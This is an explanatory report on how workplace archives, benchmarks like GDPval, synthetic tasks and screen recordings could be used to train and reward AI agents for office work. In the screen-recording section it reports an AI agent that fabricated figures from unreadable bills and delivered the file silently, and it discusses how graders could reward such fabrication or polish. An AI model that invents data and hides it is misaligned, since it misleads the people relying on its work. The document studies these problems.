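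Some offers are much higher. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot would buy it, the data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code history, project records, files and meeting transcripts, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's chief executive refused. Brokers' pitches to other companies ranged from $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Google bid $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The records include roughly 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 20.6 million shared documents, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). As of 11 November, the sale still needed a bankruptcy judge's approval.

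Sellers scrub archives too. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* lists names, addresses, phone numbers and login credentials among the things the firm removes. If the scrubber replaces every name with the same placeholder, the archive loses evidence of how people coordinated, such as the whole office taking refund questions to one colleague. Spirit's sale agreement guards against this by requiring the scrub to preserve referential integrity, as Constantin reports in *Spirit Airlines data* (2026). Links between records have to survive, which a scrubber can achieve by giving each person one consistent false name. Appen, another seller, goes further in *Enterprise data to advance frontier AI*, offering synthetic rewriting where the structure of a workflow has to survive the redaction, so a model would learn partly from a program's paraphrase of what people wrote.

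### How GDPval makes a task out of a document

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to turn professional work into gradable tasks, and includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI built GDPval to measure models, not to train them. But each task consists of a request and a deliverable (the finished product), like the contractors' uploads, so GDPval gives a good idea of what a reward made from such uploads would contain.

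Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector they took the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote requests based on their own work, attached any reference files, and supplied a deliverable. OpenAI accepts either an actual work product or a similarly constructed one, so some deliverables are reconstructions. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

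Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that someone else in that occupation could complete the task with the context provided. This is a fair requirement for a test, but it changes the record, because any knowledge from the expert's ten years in the job that the work depended on had to go into the written request before the task could pass. Contributors also had to leave out confidential content. According to the 2026 conference version by Patwardhan and colleagues, they replaced anything they had overlooked with realistic fiction.

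For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The blinding was imperfect because some models have a recognisable style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

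As a reward, this kind of comparison would have an advantage over the similarity scores that Wei and colleagues used for software, because a model's score would not depend on how closely its work resembles the expert's deliverable. The model could therefore score well with something better than the recorded work. The weakness is that the graders, though they know the occupation, are not the manager who asked for the document or the client who had to use it. For example, they can tell whether a staffing plan is thorough, but not whether two people it assigns to the same shift refuse to work together.

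Comparisons also treat all losses alike, so a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss would score a dull slide the same as a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

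### An automated grader for office work

At over an hour per comparison, human experts are too slow to grade the huge number of attempts that training requires. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built an experimental grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better deliverable. They score each verdict as 1 if it favours the model, 0 if it favours the human and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A the automated grader's, their agreement on one deliverable is

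1 − |H − A|

Averaged over all deliverables, the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random grading would produce 50% agreement, so the grader exceeded chance by about 16 points and the experts by about 21. The grader's margin over chance was roughly three quarters of the experts' margin.

Systematic grading errors are worse than random ones because training reinforces whatever the grader overrates, whereas random errors would only slow training down. The GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models rate their own answers more highly. They also marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, because the grader cannot use the internet, run most programming languages or reliably recognise non-speech sounds.

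Graders respond partly to presentation. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, especially their layout, and picked the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Over half of its PDFs had previously contained black squares, so the change partly fixed a real defect. Still, a model can improve its layout without learning anything more about the client's problem.

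### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues say the first version excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), communication between individuals, proprietary software, or access to personal information. The tasks are also one-shot, so the model cannot ask questions about the request or revise the deliverable after comments. Whoever wrote the request has already made nearly all of the judgments about what to work on, and graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified.

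In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this help by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). The shorter versions left out where in the reference files to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled especially to work out the context.

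The result supports the view that much of the work lies in understanding the assignment. But the experiment is much easier than ordinary office work, because the data was still in the files, where a thorough search could find it. A preferred format may have been known only to the manager, and a model would have to ask about it. The experiment cannot reward asking, since nobody is there to answer. Training on requests like these would reward good guesses about what a manager wants. That is useful up to a point, but a model that has learned to guess confidently may keep guessing even when it could ask a human colleague.

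Scores have risen quickly since 2025. In December of that year, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examined a win rate of 70.9% against professionals. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, now runs a version called GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models on an Elo scale, the chess system for turning wins and losses into ratings. This progress shows that models have become very good at self-contained assignments, but it shows much less about the excluded work.

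### Inventing the missing context

GDPval needed experts for every task and reviewers for every draft. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, automated the whole process and used the results for training. They begin with a file that somebody has published and have a language model, GLM-5.2, invent the job around it:

1. The model receives an occupation and a description of its duties from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It searches the public web for files that could anchor a professional task.
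2. Since one file rarely supports a complex task, the model writes companion files and a request that sets out the worker's role, the business context and the required format.
3. It writes a rubric with dozens of weighted criteria. A grader must be able to decide each one from the request or the files.
4. A separate agent, which sees only the request and the files, attempts the task and produces a reference deliverable.
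5. An evaluator scores this deliverable against the rubric. Wherever it falls short, the evaluator blames the agent, the task or the rubric, or more than one of them. The system repairs faulty tasks and rubrics and checks again, without changing the original public file.

The system accepts a task once the evaluator finds no more faults in the task or rubric. If the evaluator still traces a problem with the same criterion to the task or rubric after three rounds, the system discards the task and starts again.

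In one sample task, a mechanical engineer has to compare three ways of guarding a roll former, a machine that shapes metal strip. The engineer gets 12 files. Three are real booklets from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The other nine, including measurements, a log of observations and budget estimates, appear to be inventions. The rubric has 42 criteria and a maximum of 98 points. One criterion gives 4 points for calculating how far from the danger a hinged guard would have to be. The files supply a formula and the longest measured stopping time, 0.42 seconds, to which the engineer adds an allowance of 0.10 seconds:

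63 × (0.42 + 0.10) + 2.0 = 34.76 inches

Only 14.5 inches are available, so the hinged guard cannot go ahead as designed. The rubric also deducts 5 points if the model claims the chosen guard complies with OSHA's rules, because that decision belongs to the safety staff. This sensible criterion shows that a rubric can reward some professional restraint.

The task also includes coordination, but only as something to write down. Three criteria, worth 10 points in total, give credit for naming who is responsible for which check, such as Owen Diaz for safety and Rene Torres for maintenance. The model earns these points by copying names from one file into the right rows of a spreadsheet. It cannot ask Torres whether his crew could service the rolls with the new guard in place, because Torres is only a name. An engineer in a real factory would probably ask him before recommending anything, whereas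 the model gets credit for a plan that leaves the consultation for later.

### What training on these tasks achieved

Zhu and colleagues built 20,000 tasks this way, recorded GLM-5.2 working on them, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate the recordings. They tested the resulting model, Fx-Work-35B, on GDPval-AA v2, APEX-Agents and JobBench. APEX-Agents consists of long tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. JobBench covers work that people most want to hand over to AI. The table gives the results, with ratings from August 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

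| Model | GDPval rubric score | GDPval Elo | APEX-Agents, tasks passed | JobBench, main set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | 82.6 | 1053 | 13.4% | 15.0 |
| Fx-Work-35B, after training | 86.7 | 1352 | 25.2% | 25.2 |
| GLM-5.2, the model it imitated | 90.3 | 1510 | 29.7% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, the highest Elo reported | 91.5 | 1739 | 38.9% | 52.6 |

The gains are large. A lead of 299 points means winning about 85% of comparisons under the standard Elo formula. Performance on GDPval improved as the number of tasks grew from 5,000 to 20,000, apart from an early dip in the rubric score. The trained model takes about 89 steps per task on JobBench, up from 41.

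However, Fx-Work-35B was trained to imitate a stronger model, GLM-5.2, and on the last three measures it closed between 54% and 72% of the gap to that model. Some of that improvement might have come from copying GLM-5.2 on any reasonable set of office tasks. The training tasks also resemble the tests, since all but two of the 65 occupations belong to the nine sectors that GDPval covers. Zhu and colleagues used the rubrics to help repair the tasks but never as a reward, and they name reinforcement learning as a next step. Their experiments therefore don't show what a model would learn if it were rewarded using these rubrics.

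The table gives a reason for caution about rubric rewards. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max are only 1.2 points apart on the GDPval rubrics, but their Elo ratings imply that Qwen3.8-Max would win about 79% of direct comparisons. Another model in the study, Nex-N2-mini, scores 70.0 on the rubrics against 82.6 for the untrained Qwen model, yet has a slightly higher Elo rating. Zhu and colleagues explain that the rubric score emphasises completing the task, while Elo depends more on the quality of what a model completes. Some of that extra quality may be polish, but strong models already meet about nine tenths of the criteria, so they have little left to learn from a reward based on them. Gerek and colleagues found the same problem with rubrics for code.

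### What a consistency check can find

In the first versions of the WorkGenesis tasks, which had about 42 criteria each, the evaluator traced problems with an average of 1.66 criteria to the rubric and 0.92 to the task. Both numbers were zero after three rounds of repair, but only because the system discards any task that still has a fault. The early numbers are more informative, as they show that even a capable model often writes either requests that refer to missing information or criteria that contradict the files. Removing these errors is worthwhile because a reward containing them would teach a model to ignore its materials.

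The check covers only criteria that the reference deliverable did not fully meet, so the evaluator never examines a wrong criterion that the agent happens to satisfy. This could easily happen because GLM-5.2 writes the task, attempts it and judges it. If it wrongly treats a calculation as standard practice, it will include it in the criteria, perform it and award full marks. Using a second model or an engineer in any of these roles would catch more of these errors.

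The check also cannot detect a missing criterion. Suppose the operators of the real machine used to tie a guard open because it slowed down threading, and everybody on the line knew this. An experienced engineer would choose a design that nobody needs to tie open. But if no file mentions the habit, the request, files and rubric are still consistent with each other, even though they leave out something the original workers knew. WorkGenesis also requires that a grader can decide every criterion from the request or files, so knowledge from elsewhere could not enter the rubric even if somebody remembered it.

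*Rubrics as Rewards* instead takes its criteria from a finished answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer, and had it write separate criteria that a grader could apply without seeing that answer. From a memo that recommends the cheaper of two suppliers because the other delivers late, a model could derive an essential criterion (recommends the cheaper supplier), an important one (mentions the late deliveries) and a pitfall (compares only prices). These criteria capture some of the expert's judgment, because the expert chose to mention the late deliveries. That probably explains why rubrics based on reference answers worked better in the paper's medical experiment than rubrics written without them. But the rubric would still give no credit for calling one of the supplier's old customers if the memo didn't mention the call.

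Careful checking also removes some of the repair work that real jobs involve. Real files disagree with each other, and real requests refer to attachments that the sender forgot, so someone has to notice and sort it out. WorkGenesis treats an unintended contradiction as a defect and removes it, and GDPval's reviewers make sure that the context is sufficient. Both still include difficulties, such as the guard that is too close to the machine, but the files contain everything needed to resolve them. A model trained only on cleaned tasks would learn that its materials are complete and that any problem has an answer somewhere in the folder.

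### Whether messages preserve the coordination

Buyers of company archives are partly paying for the messiness of real work. Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* reports that the head of micro1, which sells a simulated company for agents to practise in, argues that accurate testing requires the noise of real workplaces. TechSpot argues that internal messages show how teams coordinate and resolve ambiguity. In an example from 财联社, a ticket records that an employee cannot log in, a Slack thread contains the engineers' discussion of the cause, an email has the solution, and the code history has the change. Someone with only the ticket and the code change would miss the diagnosis.

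Aranda and Venolia's 2009 study of bugs at Microsoft is still the best evidence on how much messages add. Email and other electronic traces supplied most of the events missing from the bug records, but only after a person read them closely. Current language models could probably do much of that reading, so a message archive is more valuable now than it was then.

An archive may therefore preserve a lot of coordination that finished files leave out, especially in companies that communicated mostly in writing. Prices may reflect this. The head of Surge AI's work on simulated workplaces told MIT Technology Review that one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together, if the conversations are varied and deep enough.

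Calls and meetings are harder to recover. When somebody writes "can I ring you?", the matter has often just become difficult, and the thread may resume an hour later with a decision and no explanation. Mercor's offer to Warmly included meeting transcripts, and some of the brokers' pitches that WIRED reviewed asked for call transcripts. Transcripts fill the gap only for recorded conversations, and people may speak less frankly when they are being recorded. No archive would include the colleague at the next desk who overheard the address in the insurance office.

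Even where the messages survive, the reward depends on how the developer uses them. The easiest method is to load the archive into a simulated workplace, set a task, and grade the final document. In the insurance office, the warning about duplicate claims might be a chat message that the model can find by searching. The reward would encourage thorough searching, which is useful. But the handler's colleague gave the warning at the right moment without being asked, and in another case the handler would have had to know whom to ask. Searching an archive gives the model no practice at either. The developer also has to cut the archive off when the task begins, or the model can look up what the company decided.

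A simulated colleague who answers questions would make it possible to reward a model for asking them. Someone then has to write what the colleague knows. The simulation can use any answer recorded in the archive, but if the original answer was given by telephone, a model has to invent one, as WorkGenesis invents its measurements. Training on the reward will then lead the trained model to expect colleagues like the invented ones.

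It is unclear how much any of this improves training. MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. One useful test would be to build two versions of the same simulated company, one with its messages and one with only its finished files, train a model on each, and compare the models on jobs where success depends on consulting someone. High prices show that buyers expect a benefit, but they aren't further evidence of one, because buyers have the same reasons to expect it as everyone else.

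Appen acknowledges on its sales page that records show "what was decided, rarely why" and offers a more direct remedy, notes from the people who did the work. Interviews filled gaps and corrected mistakes in the Microsoft histories, but they require people who are available and still remember the work. Aranda and Venolia asked about recently closed bugs, whereas Spirit's employee records go back to 1986 and the airline has laid off its staff.

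## Recordings of keystrokes and screens

A company archive holds what people wrote and finished. A recording of the keyboard and screen also captures the steps in between, such as which file they opened first and which figure they went back to correct. It is the closest record of computer work as it happens, but it contains very little about why people did what they did.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

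In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of the screen. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered work-related apps and websites. Its purpose, according to an internal memo cited in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, was to improve Meta's models where they struggle to use a computer as people do, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

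A second, more ambitious memo, by Meta's chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, called for agents to do most of the work while employees direct and review it, and to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". He did not explain how Meta would train the agents, though a spokesman confirmed that the recordings would be one input. One obvious reward function would credit agents for work that nobody corrected. But an employee might take over because the agent made a mistake, because of a personal preference, or because a customer has just rung, and the recording looks much the same in each case. An unnoticed mistake, like the duplicate payment in the insurance office, would count as a success.

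At first, employees could not opt out on a work laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the tool could observe Gmail, and that Bosworth suggested worried employees avoid checking personal email at work. Privacy and labour law kept Meta from running the programme in Europe. By early June a staff petition had over 1,500 signatures, and Meta began to let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, as Toohey reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). AIChief's *Meta Curbs Employee Tracking & AI Tool*, which summarises a report by The Verge, lists people who handle sensitive content or work remotely among those eligible for exemption.

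These concessions were reasonable, but they affect which work a model could learn from. People are most likely to pause the recorder for a complaint, a dismissal or a difficult negotiation, where judgment matters most. People who know they are being recorded may also handle delicate matters by telephone instead. Exempting remote workers removes the people whose coordination is probably most visible on screen, since they can't walk over to a colleague's desk. A pause can also hide unrelated work. *X-SYNTH* (2026) cites field research in which office workers had about ten areas of work in progress at once and switched between them every twelve minutes on average, so a half-hour pause would usually cover more than one area.

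Meta announced on 22 June that it was suspending the programme, which had lasted about two months. On 18 June it had discovered a flaw that exposed the recorded data to its whole workforce, and a first attempt to fix it failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026). The exposed material included private conversations, information about performance, and transcriptions, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). The recordings evidently held much more than menus and shortcuts, including some of the talk that finished files leave out.

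The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. A voluntary programme would miss people who object to being recorded and work that participants don't want to show. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the data, so nobody outside the company can compare the recordings with what any model learned from them.

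### From keystrokes to goals

A raw recording is a long list of tiny events, from which a developer has to infer what the person was trying to do. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025), researchers hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data or designing a company's landing page, and recorded 48 sessions. The average session contained 5,831 raw actions. Merging consecutive key presses, scrolls and rapid double clicks reduced this to 981.

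A program next cut each session into steps. It compared consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and made a cut wherever the average squared difference was large, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. This produces too many cuts, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore merged neighbouring pieces that seemed to belong together, such as widening columns, bolding a header row and adding borders, which became a single step of formatting a data sheet. It also gave each step a goal, then summarised small goals into larger ones until it reached the whole task.

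The researchers had the same model check the result. It judged that the actions fitted the stated goal in 92.8% of the steps in human sessions, and that 83.8% of steps were distinct from their neighbours. They then compared the model's verdicts with human judgments using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.637 for whether the actions fit the goal and 0.781 for whether the steps are distinct. Both values are respectable for a task like this.

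However, these checks test only whether the goal inferred by the labelling model fits the actions, not whether the person had that goal. Somebody who adds borders to a table may be making it presentable for a client or separating the rows to check them more easily, and "format the data sheet" fits both. The researchers at least knew the overall goal of every session, because they had assigned the task. Meta's software recorded ordinary work, where a labelling model would first have to identify which actions belong to the same job, a difficulty that also arises with business event logs. Jiang and colleagues' success in regrouping shuffled sessions suggests that models can do much of this sorting, but it doesn't show that they can identify why somebody did the job.

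The researchers applied the same method to 64 sessions by the AI agents ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands. At a high level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order, but the details of their work differed a great deal. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, while people mostly clicked through applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. When designing a landing page, every agent made a version for laptops only, but two of the three people also made theirs work on phones and tablets, probably because employers usually expect that.

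Some of the agents' failures were hard to see in the finished product. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a normal-looking file without mentioning the problem. The inferred goals often concealed such behaviour too. A step in which the agent invented entries might be labelled as writing a script to extract data from receipts, which repeats the user's instruction. Rewarding the agent for completing the inferred steps would therefore have rewarded the fabrication. The researchers suggest that training may reinforce this behaviour if it rewards agents merely for producing an output.

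The study tested agents from 2025, whose success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and we can't infer from it how often current agents fabricate data. The problem with the labels is more likely to persist, because it comes from using the instruction that preceded the actions to describe them.

The recordings did help in the bills task. When the researchers gave the agent the steps a person had followed, it went through the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. In another task, where the agent could not get past finding the right files, a human's steps made no difference, apparently because the agent's difficulty was in carrying out the procedure rather than working out what it was.

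Recordings of office work also show more and more AI use. About a quarter of the human sessions involved AI tools. People who handed a whole task to AI spent their time reviewing and debugging, and their steps matched those of unassisted workers only 40.3% of the time, compared with 84.0% among unassisted workers. Meta has been urging its staff to use agents, so its recordings may show a lot of people supervising agents. That could be useful for Bosworth's purposes, but much of supervision is reading something and deciding to leave it alone, which produces hardly any clicks.

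### What an open window reveals

Researchers who study office work have a simpler tool, active window tracking, which logs which programs and windows are active at each moment. In *ExOAR*, Beerepoot, Stein Dani and Lu (2025) argue that only the person involved can meaningfully interpret many of these traces. They built a tool in which a language model proposes an interpretation and the worker corrects it. The worker states their profession, and the model suggests the kinds of things people in that profession deal with and the activities they carry out. It then picks out particular courses, papers and colleagues from the window titles and assigns activities to the titles.

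One of the three researchers tried it on their own data from April 2025. The model's initial list left out conferences, which took up a significant part of their time, so they had to add them. At the end, they reviewed ten labelled titles and changed the activity for four. The model had labelled one window as designing exams when grading exams was a better description. Another title contained the name of a conference, and the model inferred that the researcher was organising it, but the work in that window was unrelated to organising. An academic might have such a window open to submit a paper or review somebody else's.

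Ten titles are far too few to estimate an error rate, and a recorder like Meta's would often settle such cases, because its snapshots would show whether the exam on screen contained student answers. Still, the corrections show that the researcher had the missing knowledge and could supply it in moments, which suggests that developers should ask the people they record about a sample of their work. Beerepoot's *A Month’s Worth of Labelled Active Window Tracking Data* is a public example, with four weeks of window records labelled for this kind of research.

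Even a perfectly labelled screen recording would leave out work done away from the screen. For *Capturing and Analysing Employee Behaviour*, researchers followed six people at a professional services company through a workday with an observer, screen recordings and timesheets, collecting 136 hours of data. No single method recorded all of their work accurately, on screen, away from it and in overtime.

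### What models learn from demonstrations

The best evidence about what a model learns from such recordings comes from demonstrations recorded to train models. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 such demonstrations. Paid contributors recorded themselves doing tasks on their own computers and described each task. The tasks averaged 18.6 steps, while *X-SYNTH* cites a collection of real production workflows that averaged 178.

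The training is imitation learning, and each example pairs a screenshot with the person's next action. In a screenshot taken just before a click, the cursor is often already over the right button, so a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a frame from before the mouse began to move.

A model trained only to copy the recorded actions completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs agents in real desktop software and checks the results with scripts. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for every step. They gave it the task, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the action the person had taken, with a red marker where the person had clicked. It also identified mistaken or redundant steps, which they left out of the training. A model trained on a similar number of recordings, with this reasoning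 and other changes to the training, completed 18.5% of the tasks. Their largest model completed 45.0%, compared with 5.0% for the model they started from, but its training also included a lot of general data and 8,000 runs by other AI agents.

The gains are real, but Claude wrote the reasons in the training data afterwards, to fit actions it already knew. It is unlikely to get the reason for a click on "Save" wrong. But if the person acted on something they had heard in a meeting, Claude would have to find a reason on the screen, and the trained model would learn to act for that reason. This is a version of the problem with copying a better-informed person, which is clearest in recorded driving.

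In another test, Wang and colleagues measure the skills separately. They give a model the situation at each step of a held-out recording and check whether its next action is acceptable. The table shows the percentage of acceptable actions.

| Model | Mouse actions | Typing and shortcuts | Ending the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before training | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B, trained from it | 81.9 | 66.1 | 55.7 |
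| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 71.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 |

OpenCUA-32B is better than OpenAI's agent at operating the software, partly because it trained on recordings from the same collection, but it is much worse at recognising when it has finished. Each recording has only one ending, marked by a "terminate" command that the processing software, not the person, adds after the last recorded step. The model can learn what a screen tends to look like when people stop, but the recordings don't show what people looked at before deciding that the job was done.

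Later work casts doubt on whether human recordings are needed even for operating software. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) further trained a model that already completed 26.3% of OSWorld tasks. Training on AgentNet lowered its score to between 8% and 10%, while training the same starting model on 93,000 computer-generated runs raised it to 45.0%. The generated set was about four times as large as AgentNet, and its examples exactly matched the format the model would encounter in use, so the comparison doesn't show that human behaviour caused the lower score. Nor does it contradict the OpenCUA results, since those models could do very little before training. *OS-Wizard* (2026) reports a similar success in specialised desktop software, where training on 10,900 automatically collected and checked runs, guided by tutorials, raised accuracy by 58.2 percentage points to 64.1%.

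Software is a good place for a model to practise by itself, because a program can often check afterwards whether the right file or setting exists. This weakens the case for recording employees to teach models menus and shortcuts. The better reason to record them is that they choose what to do and decide when it is good enough, which generated tasks cannot supply. Existing demonstrations contain little of this either. *CUA-Suite* (2026) offers about 55 hours of expert video covering 10,000 tasks, or roughly 20 seconds per task, which is long enough to show where a button is. In its evaluations, locating things on the screen was still the main bottleneck for models that operate software.

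Developers have also begun to use recordings to build the grader. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) combines human demonstrations, including AgentNet's, with runs by 30 AI agents to train a model that scores videos of computer use. Such a grader could detect that an agent typed invented figures without opening the bills, which a check of the finished spreadsheet might miss. But it can score only what appears on the screen. In the insurance office, the handler ticks "report received" after phoning the surveyor. An agent could tick the same box without phoning anyone and get the same reward, because the two videos would be identical.

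## Service calls and customer support

Service work has left records for decades. A repair visit produces a ticket with the complaint, the parts used and the time taken, and a support chat produces a full transcript. Evidence suggests that a model could learn much more from the chat transcripts than from the repair tickets. Studies of repair technicians found that much of their skill lay in conversations that no ticket mentioned, whereas a support assistant trained on chat transcripts helped beginners work much more like experienced agents.

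### How copier technicians found faults

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who serviced Xerox's large office copiers. He worked at PARC, the company's research centre, and took Xerox's training on one of the machines so he could follow the technicians' conversations. His ethnography, *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996), describes their work based on long observation. Brand retells much of it in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*.

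The technicians usually worked alone, but they ate together when they could and talked about copiers. Orr found that they solved many of their hardest faults by talking. A technician with a puzzling machine often knew many facts about it but couldn't make sense of them together, so colleagues told "war stories" about similar faults to see whether an older explanation fitted. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007) quotes Orr's view that these stories were especially credible because the listeners knew how competent the storyteller was.

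One war story concerned a new circuit board in the Xerox 1075. A short in a dicorotron, one of four parts that manage the electrical fields used in copying, used to burn out the old board. The new board survived such a short, but the machine shut down and displayed the error code E053, which could have many causes. The documentation for E053 listed components to replace and did not mention dicorotrons. Occasionally the machine also displayed F066, and the documentation for that code pointed directly to the faulty part. The storyteller and a colleague spent four hours on the problem before they got both codes together.

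The ticket for that visit would probably show the error codes, one new dicorotron and four hours of labour. A model that imitated it would learn to replace the dicorotron when both codes appear, but not to keep restarting a crashing machine until the second code shows up, which was the useful part of the story. However, the 1075 kept its own error log. A model with thousands of these logs and the matching parts lists might well discover the pattern, though only after enough technicians had each spent four hours on the same fault.

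The technicians' work with customers would be much harder to recover. About half of the problems came from misuse, and the technicians had a saying: "Don't fix the machine, fix the customer." Customers loaded paper with the curl the wrong way up, or reused sheets that had picked up oil on their first pass and made the rollers slip. Technicians taught them to avoid these mistakes and to describe faults in useful terms, such as where in the cycle the paper had stopped. Technicians worried more about a colleague upsetting their customers than about what the colleague might do to the machine. Geiger's (2008) review of the book highlights Orr's conclusion that the job was to maintain a three-way relationship between technician, customer and machine.

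Customers' reports were also unreliable. Orr watched one technician start a visit by examining the copies in the wastebasket, which showed a different problem from the one the customer had described. A ticket listing only the customer's complaint and the replaced part would make it look as if the technician had chosen the part because of the complaint.

Xerox judged service by measures such as the cost of parts, time per visit, unscheduled visits and callbacks. A reward function built from these would favour quick visits with few parts. Spending ten minutes showing a customer how to load paper would lower the score for that visit. The lesson might prevent a callback, but the reward function could encourage it only if the scoring period were long enough and the developer credited the visit for the avoided callback.

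### The manual and the cheat sheet

Xerox's manuals contained decision trees that told technicians which test to do next and which part to replace. The company adopted this style after the Vietnam War, when fewer people arrived with military technical training and it planned to hire less skilled staff. It soon gave up the hiring plan but kept the manuals. The engineers who designed the machines wrote the manuals without the technicians' input, and the manuals could not cover faults that appeared later. Some procedures ended in absurd advice, such as replacing every circuit board in the copier. Technicians did value the schematic diagrams because they helped them trace causes.

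Managers believed that good service meant uniform service, so copier technicians had to appear to follow the manual. One technician told a PARC researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual because an inspector might take them as a sign of nonstandard work. He then showed the researcher a separate sheet of tips for difficult problems. The inspectors' record would show an unmarked manual and a series of repaired copiers. A model trained on that record would attribute repairs to the manual even when the tips had helped.

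Copier technicians who could not find the cause of a fault sometimes resorted to "shotgunning", which meant swapping in new parts until the fault went away. They disliked it because they learned nothing for next time and could not tell the customer what had been wrong. A reward for leaving the copier working would score shotgunning as highly as a diagnosis, apart from the cost of the parts.

An obvious remedy is to attach reasons to the recorded steps, but Moran, Russell and colleagues (1988) concluded that this was hard to do afterwards. In *Semantics of Procedures*, a Xerox report for the US Army that Orr helped to write, they describe putting repair procedures on a computer and analysing the goal of each step. They found that explanations of single steps lost the broader principles behind the procedure. They then built a prototype that developed service instructions from the machine's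 design documents, where the reasons still existed.

Current language models explain procedures much better than the tools of the 1980s did, but OpenCUA used a similar method, with Claude writing reasons for recorded clicks. The Xerox experience suggests first looking for a document where someone gave the reasons at the time.

### When the ticket replaces the conversation

The paperwork at Xerox left out the technicians' talk but didn't stop it. In *Transforming Work* (1995), the anthropologist Patricia Sachs describes a trouble-ticket system at a telephone company she studied. The system scheduled repair jobs and sent them to workers, splitting a job into separate tickets and tracking the time spent on each. Workers had previously solved difficult faults by talking them through with each other, but the system cut these conversations because they weren't part of anyone's ticket.

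Suppose one worker spends six minutes on a fault, gets halfway to a diagnosis and passes the fault on. The next worker, unaware of that progress, starts again and takes 50 minutes. A reward for short tickets would give the first worker an excellent score and the second a poor one, although a five-minute call between them might have saved most of the time. A model trained on these ticket records would learn to hand faults over quickly. The records would also look unusually complete, because they account for every minute of every ticket.

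Sachs and her colleagues wanted workers to take part in designing such systems. *Formal modeling for work systems design* (Clancey, Jordan and colleagues, 1993), which Sachs co-wrote, describes redesign teams that include workers as well as managers and analysts, and a process that focuses on workers' reflection on their own work.

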